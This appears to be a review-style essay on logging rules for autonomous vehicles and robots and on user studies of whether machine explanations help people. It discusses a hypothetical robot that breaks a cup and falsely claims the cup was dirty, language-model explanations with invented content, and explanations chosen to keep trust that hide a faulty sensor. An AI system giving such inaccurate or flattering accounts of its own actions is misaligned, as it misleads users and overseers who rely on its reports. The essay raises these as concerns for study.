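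| Item | Ethical black box (2022 draft) | UN Regulation 157 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the policy | Sensor values and images, optional | None |
| Internal memory and beliefs | Decision code and reason, optional | Reason for some events |
| Software version | Robot's version number, optional | Required |
| Settings | Only in a field the manufacturer defines | None |
| Random draws | Only in a field the manufacturer defines | None |
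| Timing | To the millisecond | Accurate to within one second |
| Commands issued | Optional | Start of certain manoeuvres |
| Commands executed | Optional | None |
| Outcomes | Only as later sensor values show them | Collision, yes or no |

The regulation's record can show whether the system or the driver was in control, but it doesn't contain enough to replay a decision. It has no sensor inputs, and its time stamps may be off by a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m. A car's crash recorder adds physical measurements, but the separate UN regulation on these recorders (reproduced on EUR-Lex) does not cover the date, time and place of the event. Regulation 157 helps connect the two records by requiring a time-stamped entry whenever something triggers the crash recorder.

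Newer rules come closer to what a replay needs. In June 2026, the UN forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The guidance behind its recording rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, calls for continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. In April, the responsible working group also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

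Fourteen seconds of images would have captured the red car coming out of the side street, but they may not be what the policy received, and they don't include its memory or random draws. A recorder that saves data only when triggered may also keep nothing about a strange decision that ended well. A technician would want to investigate the delivery robot's false alarm even though it caused no collision.

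The EU's AI Act is more general. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), the logs must cover risks and modifications to the system, data for monitoring it after sale, and data on its operation, and companies must keep them for at least six months. These categories describe what the logs are for, so a log of faults, alarms and operating hours might arguably cover all three and still be useless for a replay. Six months can also be too short, since a dispute over an injury may take longer to reach an investigator.

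An amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The AI Act will also no longer apply directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The European Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under that regulation, so what robots covered by it must log will depend on the requirements the Commission adopts.

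## Do the explanations help the people who get them?

An engineer with a complete record can compute a correct explanation and check it by replay, but that explanation may not help the passenger or caregiver who receives it. Researchers test this with user studies, and the results depend heavily on what they measure. Studies may measure whether people like an explanation, trust the system more after hearing it, predict its behavior better, or notice when something is wrong. Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the others.

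### Liking the explanation

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations of a driverless car's behaviour with explanations written by people, partly because they knew of no reproducible, publicly available method that they could meaningfully compare with CEMA. In a first survey, 54 people watched animated videos of the four traffic scenarios and wrote 408 explanations of the car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers discarded 26 empty ones, such as "I don't know", and asked other participants to judge the rest for quality, causal content and trustworthiness. They published an extended version of the dataset, called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), which has 1,308 explanations of 14 scenarios.

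In a second survey, 200 people rated explanations from 1 to 5. For each scenario, they saw ten from a pool of 30, made up of the 25 best-rated human explanations and five from CEMA. Ratings averaged about 3.3. Overall, CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher than the human ones. The difference was 0.22 points when the survey did not reveal which explanations came from CEMA, and only this second difference was statistically significant.

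This is a good result for CEMA, given that it was competing with the best of the human explanations. But the people who wrote those explanations and the people who rated them had seen only the video and could not look inside the car's planner, so a high rating means that an explanation fits what a viewer can see.

Findings differ on whether people prefer explanations built from fixed templates or written by a language model. According to Love and colleagues' paper on behaviour trees, participants in a 2024 study by LeMasurier and colleagues found a language model's explanations of robot failures less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, 32 participants each saw ten actions by simulated agents and chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred the language model's explanations to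 templated ones, and did not prefer human-written explanations to the model's.

The templates' content probably explains part of this disagreement. In the 2023 study, the templated sentences often included unhelpful details such as "not in room", while the language model and the human writers tended to pick more relevant features, and usually the same ones. A template that starts from a well-chosen reason would avoid this problem.

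### Trusting the system

Gyevnar and colleagues also asked their 200 participants how much they trusted driverless cars. Half answered before rating the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards, a small but statistically significant difference. For comparison, people with experience of automated vehicles scored 0.33 points higher than those without.

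The increase cannot be attributed to CEMA alone, because on average fewer than two of the ten explanations for each scenario came from CEMA. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly tended to trust driverless cars more, and the researchers found no such link for the human explanations. They suggest that CEMA's explanations may be better at improving trust. But trust could also affect the ratings. CEMA often justifies a manoeuvre by the time it saves, and several participants said they would rather the car drove cautiously. Someone who already trusts driverless cars may find "it will decrease the time to goal" a more acceptable reason.

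*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of explanations from the effect of the driving. Its 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, each in three versions. The car drove correctly, and in exactly the same way, in all three. In one version, it correctly explained what it was doing and why. In another, it was right about what it was doing but gave a wrong reason. In the third, it was wrong about both.

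Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and more eager to take control. They also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving had not changed. More serious errors had larger effects. A convincing explanation might also make bad driving look better. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this, and they cite earlier work in which it was hard to build trust in a poorly performing system with explanations.

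Higher trust is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation matches the process that produced the decision, but listeners judge it by what they already believe and can observe. The passer-by who hears that the delivery robot stopped for a red light can see the light, but not that the robot's rule ignores it. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. The owner will believe this until they find the pieces. The survey also notes that accurate explanations do not necessarily build trust. If the delivery robot reported that its sensor had misjudged the distance by 0.8 m, a sensible listener would trust it less.

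*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment that shows why lower trust can be useful. In each of three missions, participants worked with a robot that surveyed eight locations and gave its assessment of each one. Four of the robot's eight versions had a faulty camera. The versions also differed in whether they explained their assessments with a confidence level, with the readings of two or three sensors, or not at all. People rated the robot with the working camera more positively but did not necessarily make better decisions with it. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions.

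Suppose the faulty robot is right about five of eight locations. Someone who always follows its advice makes five correct decisions, but someone who overrules it when the camera contradicts the other sensors might make seven, while trusting the robot less.

### Predicting what the system will do

*What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) tested prediction outside the laboratory. For 32 hours over four days, a robot in the entrance hall of a university building tried to start conversations with passers-by. For each person it could see, the robot multiplied its confidence that it had detected the person's body correctly by an engagement score based on distance and mutual gaze. It greeted the person with the highest product, or nobody in particular if that product was too low.

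Anyone who walked up to the robot could take a short test on its tablet. The robot showed them a picture and a description of its latest decision. One group received only the description, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." A second group also received a reason, such as "because they were looking at me." A third group received the reason and a counterfactual statement that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking. Everyone then had to predict what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were in the same scene. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

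| Explanation | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

The reason appeared to help, but the counterfactual statement appeared to cancel the benefit. Love and colleagues report both effects as statistically significant in their regression models, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 0.23. Both gaps in the table are smaller than that, so a simple comparison of the averages would not rule out chance.

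The researchers offer two possible causes but say they cannot determine the cause from their data. The extra sentence may have given people too much to take in. Love adopts this as the working hypothesis in *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, a poster on his doctoral research, and plans more user studies to test it. Alternatively, the sentence may have misled people about what the robot wanted. A robot that says it would have approached Person C if C had been more engaged may sound as if it preferred C and settled for A.

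The result concerns only whether the robot should say the counterfactual out loud. It does not count against searching for counterfactuals, because the robot used such a search to find the reasons. Love and colleagues also cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which similar contrastive explanations from an advice-giving system did not significantly improve people's predictions.

Understanding an agent better may not help people to use it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a method of the same name, which generates counterfactual images by image translation. Participants who saw these images earned 50 per cent of the possible score for working out the strategies of game-playing agents, compared with 37 per cent in another study that the paper cites. However, they were no better at choosing the right agent for a given job, and they were not satisfied with the explanations.

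### Finding the fault

Counterfactuals did much better in a study by Olson and colleagues, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders about equally well, though one could not see its own ship. Sixty people without machine learning expertise watched both agents play and guessed which was faulty. They then studied 20 screenshots, each paired with an altered version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. Afterward, they guessed again and said what they thought the faulty agent could not see.

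Half of the participants saw changed screens that a neural network had generated. The other half saw the most similar real screen from 25 million recorded game steps.

| Changed screens | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Right flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real, most similar | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The generated screens were less realistic than the real ones but closer to the original. The ship never moved in the generated screens for the flawed agent, which was a strong clue. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The fall from 19 to 14 could be chance, but the real screens clearly did not help people as much as the generated ones. Even so, all 60 participants said that the explanations had been useful, so a developer who asked only for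 opinions would not have found the problem with the real screens.

The result is limited partly because the researchers adjusted the flawed agent's generator so that the changes it made would be easy to see. The task was also to find a lasting defect, and an explanation that reveals one over ten screenshots may be much less informative about a single decision.

Non-experts had less success with counterfactuals about car crashes in a highway simulation. In *ACTER* (2024), participants studied crashes with explanations of how different earlier actions would have prevented them. They then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change. They were right in 42.59 per cent of cases, compared with 42.22 per cent for people whose explanations did not suggest a different action.

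In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), explanations helped people identify what had gone wrong in 12 simulated robot tasks and how to fix it. Of the 45 participants, some received no explanation, some a hand-written one and some a computer-generated one. Both kinds of explanation included what the robot had done earlier, and the generated ones worked as well as the hand-written ones. By a calculation from the reported statistics, the type of explanation, or the lack of one, accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in how well people identified failures and 18 per cent in how well they identified solutions.

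The results most likely differ because the tests did. The people helping the robot had an explanation of the failure in front of them, while the people judging crashes had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. A technician repairing a robot would also have the explanation at hand, but a passenger judging a car's next manoeuvre would have to rely on the explanation of an earlier one.

### Would people notice a false explanation?

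Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study evidently reacted to false explanations, but the conditions were unusually good for noticing them. Participants could see the road, knew how driving works, and watched the same drive with a true explanation and two false ones. They also gave only ratings and were not asked whether each explanation was true.

People seem to do worse when checking is harder. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system anyway. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants compared pairs of explanations that language models had written about an agent's behaviour. Some contained invented content, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much people preferred explanations with and without it. Participants were asked about helpfulness,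 so some may have noticed a mistake and still chosen the explanation.

The problem is greatest for people who depend on a machine because they cannot check the scene themselves. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a study of a robotic guide dog whose explanations come from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The study compares explanations based on three amounts of navigation data, measuring how good people find them and how much they trust the robot. The two smaller amounts can leave out obstacles that the largest one includes. A user who cannot see an omitted obstacle has no reason to rate the explanation lower.

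All of this evidence is indirect. A better experiment would use a scene with two visible reasons for the same decision, only one of which the robot used. For example, a delivery robot might stop because of a pedestrian while the light is also red. Some participants would be told the true reason, and others would be told that the robot stopped because of the red light. The researchers would ask participants whether the explanation was true, and then what the robot would do at a green light with a pedestrian just as close. People who believed the false explanation would expect it to drive on. Ratings of clarity or trust might not differ between the groups.

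### What one true explanation leaves out

A true explanation can also mislead people. Love and colleagues' search often found several valid reasons for a greeting, and the robot picked one at random. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident of Person A, whose engagement is 0.8, and 80 per cent confident of Person C, whose engagement is 0.5. Multiplying confidence by engagement gives 0.72 for A and 0.40 for C, so the robot greets A. It can truthfully say that it chose A because A was engaged, or because C was not engaged enough. The second reason suggests that the robot was close to choosing C, but C would have needed an engagement above 0.9.

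The choice also affects what people expect next. The delivery robot's stop had two true explanations, that it would have driven on at 0.8 m/s and that it would have driven on with an error-free sensor. Suppose one person hears only the first and another only the second. A technician then repairs the sensor, and another pedestrian stands 6.0 m away.

| Speed | What the robot does | Person told about speed expects | Person told about the sensor expects |
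|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s, as before | drives on | stop | drive on |
| 2.0 m/s | stops | stop | drive on |

Each person is likely to be right once and wrong once, because each has mistaken one part of the rule for the whole rule. Testing them only on the factor they had heard about would not reveal this mistake. Love and colleagues' test had that weakness, since its question about Bob used the same variable as the explanation.

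Gajcin and Dusparic argue that counterfactuals must be selected carefully to keep users' trust, because unrealistic advice wastes users' time. That is a good reason to leave out impossible changes. But choosing among true explanations by how well they keep trust would favour the one about the robot's speed, which makes the robot sound cautious, over the one about its faulty sensor.

A search can return as many as 37 explanations, and even one extra sentence may be too much for the listener, so the robot could give one reason, mention that there are others and let the person ask for them. Love and colleagues suggest testing such follow-up questions. They also found that people scored highest, 0.37 on average, when the explanation and question were about distance, compared with slightly below zero for gaze, engagement and detection confidence. The difference was not statistically significant,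 but it would make sense to start with a reason that people can see for themselves, such as distance, as long as it is true.
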